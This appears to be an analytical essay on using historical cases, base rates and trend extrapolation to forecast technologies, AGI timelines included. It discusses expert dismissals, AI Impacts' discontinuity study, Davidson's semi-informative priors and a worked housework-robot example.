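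The other favourite example is Wilbur Wright, who reportedly told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers flew. Wilbur later gave the figure as fifty years, in a quotation that the website Quotewise prints without a source. In another account, he remembered saying that it wouldn't happen in their lifetime. Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time magazine prints that version as fact. All three versions are recollections from after the brothers had succeeded, when a gloomier forecast made a better story.

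Another of Wilbur's forecasts is less quotable, but he wrote it down at the time. In a letter of 1 January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris. Wilbur could have replied that French builders had learned from the Wrights' gliders, and that Farman's machine had no good way to control its roll. Those objections make it hard to say how wrong he was, even with the exact words and date of his forecast.

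Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the cases of Wright, Rutherford and Enrico Fermi in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky writes that in 1939, three years before building the first reactor, Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. In Szilard's recollection, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, answered ten per cent. The two estimates are equivalent, but Fermi's sounds much less foolish when stated as a 10% chance. If he had given ten such possibilities a 10% chance each, we would expect one to happen.

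### The dismissals nobody quotes

Yudkowsky argues that experts who can't see how to build a technology feel the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Everyone else has even less idea how close it is, he argues, because progress depends on the people who know the most. He doesn't claim that a technology is near whenever experts call it distant. He concedes that people who said flight was decades away were right when it was decades away, but says little else about correct dismissals.

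Sceptics have been right about many predicted or claimed technologies. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and those who doubted it were right. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists dismissed the claim within weeks, and nobody has made it work since. Sceptics were also right about the nuclear-powered bomber, which the United States spent about fifteen years trying to develop.

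Suppose we give a technology a 5% chance of arriving within five years, and then a panel of experts dismisses it. If experts dismiss technologies equally often whether or not they are about to arrive, as Yudkowsky suggests, the chance stays at 5%. If they dismiss 60% of the technologies that are about to arrive and 95% of the rest, it falls to about 3%. The anecdotes are a good reason not to treat a dismissal as proof that a technology won't arrive soon, but they would be a reason to expect it soon only if experts dismissed technologies more often when they were about to arrive.

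Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. One named a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months a system reached about 70%. This result didn't refute the forecast, but such a specific forecast was a better test of what the panel knew than a general statement that human-level AI was far off.

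### Ten jumps

Russell and Yudkowsky are concerned with how suddenly a technology can arrive. AI Impacts tried to measure this across many cases. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for *discontinuities*, or jumps in a measure of technical performance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers collected suggestions from the public, offering a bounty, and examined 38 trends in 21 areas.

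AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new value to fall well outside it.

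The researchers found 63 events that caused jumps of ten years or more. Ten of these caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Date | Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The ship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
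| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
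| 1987 | The superconductor YBCO | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Many famous inventions did not cause large, clear jumps in progress. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Eli Whitney's cotton gin caused at most a moderate jump in cotton processing, and even that is doubtful. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

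Some of the jumps are less impressive when examined in detail. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words, so the jump of 2,085 years applies only to shorter ones. The cable also failed after about a month.

The 1919 transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could set a transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then planes were already much faster than ships, so the record for crossing speed jumped. Intercontinental missiles were similar, and Grace thinks someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted that jump. An AI system could likewise improve gradually but change an industry suddenly once it became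 reliable enough to work unsupervised.

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### From 32% to 8%

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. This share is not a reliable estimate of the chance that AI will have one, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It describes the 32% as at best an upper bound for technology in general. The trends also overlap, since four of the ten events come from measures of how fast something crosses the Atlantic.

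The 32% also covers each trend's whole recorded history, which is sometimes thousands of years. The average chance of a large, robust jump was about 0.1% a year, or 2% over any twenty years. The 2% figure is more relevant to a forecast about the next two decades, though most of the jumps came after 1800, so the modern rate is probably higher.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for discontinuities. After reading briefly about each technology, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", or 24% of the 50 technologies, and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4, or 8%.

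So most of the difference between 32% and 8% comes from how people chose the cases and how strict they were. Neither number is precise. Even if Sempere had observed four jumps instead of estimating that number, a sample of 50 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies in which he saw a big jump, and found a large, robust jump in three of them. That suggests his guess of a third was about right or slightly low, but seven cases are weak evidence.

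For AI, Sempere raised the figure to about 30%, partly because GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. He admitted he had no principled method for this adjustment. It is much larger than the base rate, so the forecast depends mainly on his judgment about AI.

One reader objected that the distinction was nearly useless, because almost anything looks continuous to someone who searches afterwards for a smooth measure. Coronavirus cases rose along a smooth curve, but the pandemic still surprised most governments. On this view, we should ask whether a change was too sudden for the people it affected to respond. Sempere replied that he hadn't searched for smooth measures. He had counted radar as a big jump, for example, even though engineers improved it in many small steps during the Second World War.

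The reply is fair, but the objection is still a problem for anyone using these numbers. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. Both curves are reasonable readings of the data. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest language model of a few months earlier, but it was better at predicting text by only about as much as earlier trends implied. Whether it was a jump depends on which of these people measure, and they usually choose after seeing the result.

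### Treating each year as a trial

Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses history to estimate when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines a person who goes into isolation when AI research begins in 1956. Each year, this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI in the years ahead.

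Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The simplest way to estimate that chance is the formula used earlier for the urn of red and blue balls, (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, it gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. But it also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious goal.

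Davidson therefore replaces the 2 with a larger number, *m*:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (failures so far + *m*).

Before any failures, this chance is 1/*m*, which he calls the *first-trial probability*. It represents how hard AGI should have looked before anyone tried. The formula is also the *update rule*, because each failure adds one to the denominator and lowers the chance slightly. The table shows how much the results depend on the starting value.

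| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 50 years | Chance by 2036, after failure up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 98% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 5% | 1.5% |

The estimate falls more slowly the more confident we were in it to begin with. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which the estimate starts at 1/100 and 100 failures follow. With Davidson's usual setting, it falls to 1/200. For someone with ten times as much confidence in the original figure, it falls only to 1/110.

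To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson uses four reference classes:

- **Ambitious goals of a serious scientific field.** Physicists went from not knowing about the strong nuclear force in 1930 to an atomic bomb in 1945. Davidson thinks such goals deserve at least a 5% chance of success within 50 years, and no more than 50%. He gives this class the most weight.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He counts only two, farming and the Industrial Revolution. After allowing for faster technological progress today, he concludes that the first-trial probability should be at most about 1/100.
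- **Other exciting technologies that researchers are working on now.** If we gave all of them high chances, we would be predicting far more breakthroughs than usually happen.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** The time that mathematicians took to resolve them suggests a 6% chance of AGI by 2036. He gives this class the least weight.

From these, Davidson settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. He admits that his list of scientific cases is biased towards successes and that other people would choose differently. The first class therefore has the same weakness as the anecdotes about Rutherford and Wright, though he uses it more cautiously.

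Besides counting each calendar year as a trial, Davidson tries counting one for every 4% growth in the number of AI researchers, or for every 20% growth in the computation used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so these versions give probabilities of 8% and 15% for AGI by 2036, compared with 4% for calendar years. He gives each of the three versions a weight of 30%, and gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The weighted average is about 8%, and his full range is 1% to 18%.

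### Is AGI a series of trials?

Inventing something isn't much like repeatedly drawing from an urn. In a discussion of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, one commenter called the idea of a "first trial" meaningless and the model useless. An academic reviewer of Davidson's report objected that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, the chance of success should change after each one, but the model can represent only whether AGI exists.

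Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic. He tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps, and after a few decades its yearly chance of AGI was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. He concludes that the inputs matter more than the mathematics. The table supports this conclusion, since changing the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the answer by six.

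But the two models agree only if we have no idea how many steps remain. Davidson deliberately chose to assume this, to give people a starting point they could adjust for the state of AI research. The 8% is therefore a poor forecast to quote by itself, particularly as more evidence arrives.

For example, if nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, updating the calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, mostly because fewer years are left. The formula counts the years 2021 through 2026 as six failures, even though AI went from GPT-3 to refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis in that time.

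The computation-based version moves the other way. If the computation used for the largest models grows fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, each year contains almost nine trials. In Davidson's central case, spending on the largest training run reached $1 billion by 2036, but in 2024 Cottier and colleagues projected that it would pass that level by 2027.

AI researchers have also given much higher numbers than 8%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. But researchers' answers depend heavily on the question, so the survey doesn't show that these numbers are right. Yudkowsky cites an earlier survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans within 44 years. Others, chosen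 at random, were asked about every occupation instead, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years.

Davidson's 8% is best read as the estimate a careful person might have given in 2021 while ignoring everything AI could do. Nearly everything that has happened since is a reason to raise it. How much depends on how close today's systems are to doing virtually any cognitive task, and none of his four reference classes measures that.

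### How accurate have forecasts been?

Few people have tested whether historical analogies improve forecasts. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Experts using their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was and noted how it had ended, and the researchers derived forecasts from their answers. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, or 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

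This is decent evidence that a list of rated cases beats a vague sense of what history shows, though the experts who did best may have known more to begin with. It's weaker evidence about AI, because the experts were choosing among a few possible decisions in conflicts that resembled many others, not predicting when something would be invented. Also, nobody has direct experience of a technology that could replace human labour in every task.

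Long-range technology forecasts have a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of experts score the list in 2002. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications to be correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Computing had a steady trend that forecasters could extrapolate, which may explain the difference. But the list contained predictions of what would happen, so we can't use it to measure how often people wrongly dismissed something.

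Recent forecasts of AI have been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. When the institute scored the short-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems reached on four benchmarks, and AI specialists had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

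These four results all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so a forecaster who missed it would have been wrong about all four. Doing well on a benchmark is also easier than being able to do virtually any cognitive task. The scores are therefore good evidence that skilled forecasters underestimated AI's short-term progress, but weaker evidence that they are too cautious about AGI.

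The tournament questions were precise enough to score without much argument. Older forecasts often weren't, so their scores depend more on who is judging. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted 86% of his own predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct, while outside volunteers put the figure nearer half. Hindsight can also make scorers too generous or too harsh. They may accept a vague prediction because it now reminds them of a smartphone, or fault a reasonable doubt about an invention because that invention now seems obvious.

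## How should a forecaster reason from a historical case?

Many mistakes in using history come from starting with the outcome. Someone remembers that Rutherford was wrong about atomic power, hears experts dismiss some kind of AI, and concludes that they are probably wrong too. Forecasters can avoid much of this by working in a fixed order:

1. Decide whether the question is whether something will happen, when, in what form or by whose hand.
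2. Fix the level of description, which is how broadly to state the outcome.
3. Choose past cases by a rule, before looking at how they turned out, and include failures and abandoned projects.
4. Use dated sources to find out what informed people knew and predicted at the time.
5. Count the outcomes, and estimate what else could have happened.
6. List the causes that the past cases share with the AI case, and those they don't.
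7. Only then adjust the base rate.

Suppose most roboticists say a robot that can do ordinary housework is more than ten years away. How likely are they to be wrong?

### What would count as a housework robot?

The question needs a date and a test. For example, a forecaster could ask whether, by the end of 2036, a company will be selling a robot that can clean and tidy a home it has never been in before, with nobody controlling it. This question is about timing, and a robot of any form from any company would count. Evidence that two-legged robots often fall over would matter only if robots on wheels couldn't do the job.

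"A household robot" would be too broad, because robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for over twenty years. A company could sell a very useful robot that didn't iron, so "a robot that irons shirts" would be too narrow.

A forecaster comparing how long past technologies took to arrive should measure each one to the same milestone, such as the first demonstration or widespread use. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a talk in 1987 that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. Almost forty years later, the leading American company has a licence for about 4,000 driverless cars in San Francisco, still a small number for a whole city. Depending on the milestone, the self-driving car arrived in 1987 or is still arriving. Brooks thinks people confuse the time a research idea needs with the time a product takes to spread, which is typically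 20 years or more even for software.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the moment a capability exists from its wide use and its effects on society. One group of AI researchers gave 2047 as their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. For the robot question, a past technology should count as having arrived once people could buy or use it, not when someone first demonstrated it.

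### Choosing cases before looking at the results

The political scientist Alexander George warns that drawing lessons from a single case is dangerous. A larger set of cases is safer if it comes from a list written before anyone knew the results.

Japan's government has surveyed experts on future technologies every five years since 1971, which has produced a list of forecasts that includes both successes and failures. The first survey covered 644 topics. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that later panels judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to have come true at least in part. The failures include two forecasts from 1992, an HIV vaccine by 2003 and a worldwide network of ISDN, a kind of digital telephone line, by 2004. The vaccine proved too difficult, and other technology replaced ISDN.

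For the robot question, a forecaster could randomly pick 100 of the topics that the typical expert in 1971 placed after 1981 and count how many had arrived by the end of 1981. The later panels didn't compare expected and actual dates, because it is often hard to say exactly when something arrived, so the forecaster would have to do that work. If 5 of the 100 had arrived, the estimated base rate would be 5%, though with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

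Stories about surprises can make them seem much more common than they are. In the Japanese survey of 1997, sent out just before Dolly the cloned sheep was announced, experts expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015, though Dolly had been born in July 1996. If people retell only the five surprises from the 1971 list and leave out the other 95 cases, a technology will seem certain to arrive within ten years of experts calling it distant.

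More generally,

odds of a surprise among retold cases = true odds × (chance of retelling a surprise / chance of retelling a correct dismissal).

If 5% of historical cases are surprises, and people are 500 times as likely to retell a surprise as any other case, then 96% of the retold cases will be surprises (2,500 to 95). If the base rate were 20%, the figure would be 99%. So a forecaster could hardly tell those two base rates apart, even by carefully counting the retold cases.

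*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* shows that risky practices can look profitable among surviving companies even if they make no difference overall. For example, if half the companies that take a certain risk double in value and the other half go bankrupt, the group as a whole gains nothing, but every survivor has doubled. A forecaster who studies only successful technologies could likewise conclude that bold, expensive projects usually work.

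### Which reference class?

Choosing historical cases by a rule stops forecasters from picking individual cases that suit them, but they can still pick a rule that suits them. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that we need some idea of which events are similar before we can calculate a base rate.

Success rates can differ a lot between classes. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true overall, compared with 80% for computers and communication in Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). A housework robot is partly a computer and partly a machine with motors and hands, so it's unclear which figure applies.

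The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested using more than one reference class and thinking harder if they disagree, according to Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). In the robot case, the 70% from Japan is much higher than the 5% because it covers technologies that experts expected within about thirty years and allows them decades to arrive. The 5% covers only technologies that experts placed more than ten years away, and allows them ten years. The 5% class matches the question better. If two classes match the question equally well and still disagree, the forecast should be less certain than either class alone would suggest.

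### What people knew at the time

The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt taught officials at Harvard how to use history, and published their methods in *Thinking in Time* in 1986. Their main method, as *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes it, is for officials to list what is known, what is unclear and what they are only presuming before they discuss what to do.

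The same lists help with a past case if we write them as someone at the time would have. In 1875 telegraph engineers knew that Reis's device had carried music over a wire. They did not know whether a wire could carry speech well enough for ordinary use, and they assumed that customers would pay more for multiplex telegraphy than for a telephone. Their mistake was mainly about customers, so the telephone is a better warning about misjudging markets than about misjudging what engineers can build.

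Forecasters also need to know when to start counting an invention's delay. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* counts only from when the invention was technically possible and somebody would pay for it. The author had been surprised that navies didn't signal with flags until the late 1700s, but sailors first needed telescopes to read the flags at a distance. Similarly, nobody could have built a housework robot before computers could recognise ordinary objects, so failures in the 1970s are weak evidence about the chances of building one now.

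A quotation from one famous expert is a poor record of what informed people believed. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. A survey from the time is better, but nobody had polled experts in 1967 on the 100 innovations in Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, so Muehlhauser couldn't tell how impressive their results were. Their confidence was easier to judge, because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts, about twice as many as came true.

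Researchers who test AI forecasters on past events have found further sources of look-ahead bias. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that researchers who write questions from news reports after the event produce ones nobody would have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit.

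The question "Will anyone sell a telephone by 1880?" has a milder version of the same fault, because a telegraph engineer in 1870 would more naturally have asked how many messages a wire could carry. A forecaster can avoid this by using questions that people wrote down at the time, as the Japanese surveys allow.

Paleka and colleagues also recommend using only questions that we could have confirmed by now, whatever the answer. One set of past questions included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Researchers could include it only because the answer was already yes, since nobody can confirm a no until 2036. Asking whether a technology "eventually" arrived creates the same problem, because we can never confirm a no. Asking whether it arrived within a window that closed in 1981 avoids this, because we can now confirm either answer.

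Searching old documents can bring in later knowledge too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "Wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic. A historian who searches journals of the 1870s for "telephone" will find early hints of it but miss most of what engineers were reading about.

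AI can make these searches much faster, but it has biases too. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were overconfident about future scientific advances, and that they tended to give dates that were too late. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable past situations for training AI forecasters, tells them to start from the base rate so that a vivid story doesn't dominate the forecast. That is sensible, but it doesn't help if the model took its base rate from famous cases.

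### What else could have happened?

Each of the 100 technologies had only one chance to arrive by 1981, so we can't tell from the outcome how likely it was to arrive. The forecaster can go back through the cases and estimate that probability for each.

If a forecaster's estimates of how likely each technology was to arrive are good, they should add up to roughly the number that did. Suppose five of 100 technologies arrived, and the forecaster gives those five an average chance of 50% and the other 95 an average of 3%. The total is 2.5 + 2.85, or about 5, which matches the number that arrived. But a forecaster who has read a lot about how the other 95 might have succeeded may give them an average of 13%, which makes the total about 15. If those estimates were right and the cases were independent, there would have been less than a 1% chance of five or fewer arrivals. The forecaster has almost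 certainly overcorrected for hindsight, as Tetlock and Lebow's experts did.

This check needs a full list, because someone who has only the five surprises can't tell whether the experts made a bad mistake or the technologies succeeded by luck.

### Likenesses and differences

Neustadt and May wanted officials to list the similarities and differences between a past situation and the present one whenever somebody offered an analogy. May thought that anyone who couldn't find at least three of each needed to discuss the analogy further. The self-driving car is probably the closest past case to the housework robot.

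| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| It has to work in places its designers have never seen. | It can move slowly and stop when unsure, which should help. |
| Early demonstrations took place in easy conditions. | It has to handle soft and fragile objects, which should make it harder. |
| A rare mistake can injure someone. | Its developers can start from AI models that did not exist in 1987, which should help. |

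The evidence that such lists improve decisions is thin. The book's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis, which happened over twenty years before the book came out. Donato writes that a comparison with Pearl Harbor persuaded Kennedy not to launch a sudden air strike, but Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, writes that Kennedy's advisers soon dismissed that comparison. Garzon also reports Margaret Jane Wyszomirski's criticism that the book never compares its cases systematically.

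That criticism matters for forecasting, because we can't tell from a list of differences how much each one should change a probability. The 100 cases can help us estimate this. Suppose 20 of them already had a working prototype in 1971 that did part of the job, and 3 of those 20 (15%) arrived within ten years, compared with 2 of the other 80 (2.5%). Companies have already shown robots doing some chores, so the 15% rate is more relevant. But three arrivals out of 20 is weak evidence, so we might settle on 10%, between the 15% and the overall rate of 5%.

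The forecaster can then adjust for features that the cases don't cover well. Suppose that investment as large as today's is twice as likely for a technology that is about to arrive as for one that isn't. Suppose also that half of the technologies about to arrive have to handle unpredictable physical objects, compared with 80% of the rest. In odds, the calculation is

10/90 × 2 × (0.5/0.8) = 0.139,

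which is a probability of about 12%.

Multiplying like this counts the same evidence twice if the features are correlated. Investors put money into robots partly because the prototypes work, so the factor of two should reflect only investment beyond what a working prototype would normally attract.

Neustadt and May also had officials put odds on what they expected. A forecaster who believes the 12% estimate should be willing to bet against the robot at about 7 to 1. A forecaster who is uncomfortable with that bet has probably left something out of the estimate.

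Another of their methods, "Alexander's question", is to ask what new evidence would change your mind. For the robot, that evidence might be a company offering to clean strangers' homes with no operator watching, and paying for anything the robot breaks. If several companies were doing this by 2029, 12% would be far too low.

### If one laboratory stopped

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts are more useful when they show how a decision would change the outcome. For example, if a laboratory were thinking of giving up work on an AI advance because it could be dangerous, a useful forecast would estimate how much that decision would delay the advance.

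Suppose *n* teams are working on it independently, and each succeeds at the same yearly rate, *h*. A rate of 0.2 means that a team working alone would need five years on average. The expected wait for the first success is 1/(*hn*) with all the teams, and 1/(*h*(*n* − 1)) if one withdraws. The difference is

expected delay = 1/(*h* × *n* × (*n* − 1)).

With five teams and a rate of 0.2, the delay is 1/(0.2 × 5 × 4) = 0.25 years, or three months. With two teams it would be two and a half years.

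The three-month delay is an average of two different results. There is an 80% chance that another team would have been first anyway, in which case there is no delay. There is a 20% chance that the laboratory would have been first, in which case the other four teams would need another 15 months on average.

The formula assumes that the other teams carry on as before, which is often wrong. The table shows how the delay changes if they don't.

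| After the laboratory withdraws | Combined yearly rate of the other four | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.8 | 3 months |
| The others get its chips and hire its staff | 1.0 | None |
| The others relax because they have one less rival | 0.6 | 8 months |
| The others had been relying on its ideas | 0.2 | 4 years |

A shared supplier can also make withdrawal pointless. If all five teams are waiting for the same new chip, losing one team makes no difference until the chip arrives. If all five use the same approach, they will all fail if it doesn't work. A laboratory trying something different may therefore be much harder to replace than its size suggests.

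Past cases can help a forecaster judge which row is closest. Hancock learned from Goodyear's rubber, and other companies learned from GPT-3. Both cases are reasons to take the last row seriously when one laboratory is clearly ahead and others can see what it does. But AI companies keep some of their techniques secret, so outsiders may not know who is copying whom. An estimate of "anywhere from no delay to a few years" might be more accurate than one of three months.

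### When no past case is close enough

The most serious objection to using historical cases is that advanced AI may not belong to any useful reference class. Steam engines and telephones couldn't do research or improve their own designs. If those abilities determine how fast AI develops, studying more technologies that lacked them won't improve the forecast.

Brooks would call it a "this time is different" mistake to expect AI to transform the economy faster than earlier technologies did. He argues that every technology that reshaped the economy, including electricity and shipping containers, took over 50 years of large-scale use to do it. But his examples include no technology that spread by software alone. Sarma and colleagues accept that factories took two to four decades to become more productive after first adopting electricity, but note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within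 two months. Trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory, so ChatGPT's fast adoption doesn't refute Brooks, but it is a good reason to adjust his 50 years before applying it to AI.

A forecaster can often divide a new question into parts that have precedents. We have no precedent for a machine that does all human work, but we have plenty for how long it takes to approve a medical device or build a power station. Forecasters can use these cases to limit their estimates for those parts, even if they can't use them to answer the whole question.

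Poor records of failure distort a base rate much less than relying on famous stories does, provided that somebody has looked for the failures. Suppose 5 of 100 attempts succeeded, and half of the 95 failures vanished from the archives. The forecaster would find 5 successes among about 52 cases and get a base rate of about 10% instead of 5%. The loss is worse for inventions that nobody thought of at the time, since they don't appear on any list.

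Careful reconstruction also gives forecasters many chances to get the answer they want, because they choose the list of technologies, decide what counts as arriving and judge which features matter. It helps to write the rules down first, and to have one person record the features of each case and another, who hasn't seen them, record whether the technology arrived. This separation works best with obscure technologies, because people already know whether famous ones like the telephone succeeded. If two reasonable sets of rules give estimates of 5% and 15%, the forecaster should report both.

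### Cases, trends and mechanisms

Forecasters can also extend a trend or model the process that produces the outcome. People often call all of these methods the "outside view", though Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* points out that the term originally meant roughly forecasting from a reference class. The methods use different kinds of evidence and can give different forecasts.

Extrapolating a trend works well when it measures something close to what we want to forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a human professional. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would grow from eight hours to 40 in about 16 months. This trend is much better evidence about AI programming over the next two years than anything about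 telegraphs. It is weaker evidence about AI doing housework, and we can't predict from an extrapolation when a trend will break.

A forecaster can model the mechanism to work out how far a trend has to go. Suppose cleaning a home takes 30 separate tasks, and a robot gets each one right 98% of the time. It will finish the job without a mistake only 55% of the time. To raise that to 97%, its failure rate on each task has to fall from 2% to 0.1%. If the failure rate halves every year, this takes a little over four years, and the robot could be on sale well before 2036. If it halves every three years, this takes 13 years, and the robot won't be on sale by 2036.

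The model clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because its result depends on how fast the failures fall. Models of when AGI will arrive are even more sensitive to their assumptions. Many start from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. Sarma and colleagues report that these estimates differ by orders of magnitude and that modest changes in the assumptions can move the predicted date by decades.

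Suppose the trend and the mechanism suggest a 40% chance of the robot by 2036, while the historical cases suggest 12%. Equal weighting gives 26%, and giving the trend and mechanism twice the weight gives 31%. The exact weights matter less here than finding out why the two estimates differ so much. If past technologies were usually late because the last few failures were the hardest to remove, the forecaster has a reason to doubt the fast version of the model.

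Historical cases should get little weight when we can measure directly how close a technology is. Epoch AI similarly says that Davidson's base-rate method isn't suitable when we know what fraction of the work is complete. Historical cases should also get little weight when the forecast covers only a year or two of a steady trend, or when the outcome depends on something that no past technology could do.

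Historical cases deserve more weight for questions about how people respond to a technology, such as how quickly companies reorganise or whether rivals copy a success, because people and institutions change more slowly than AI. They are also useful when a forecast looks decades ahead and nobody knows which trend will last. For AGI itself, no method has a record of success, because none of the forecasts has reached its target date. A forecaster who gets a probability of 10% from history and 60% from a trend has good reason to prepare for both outcomes.
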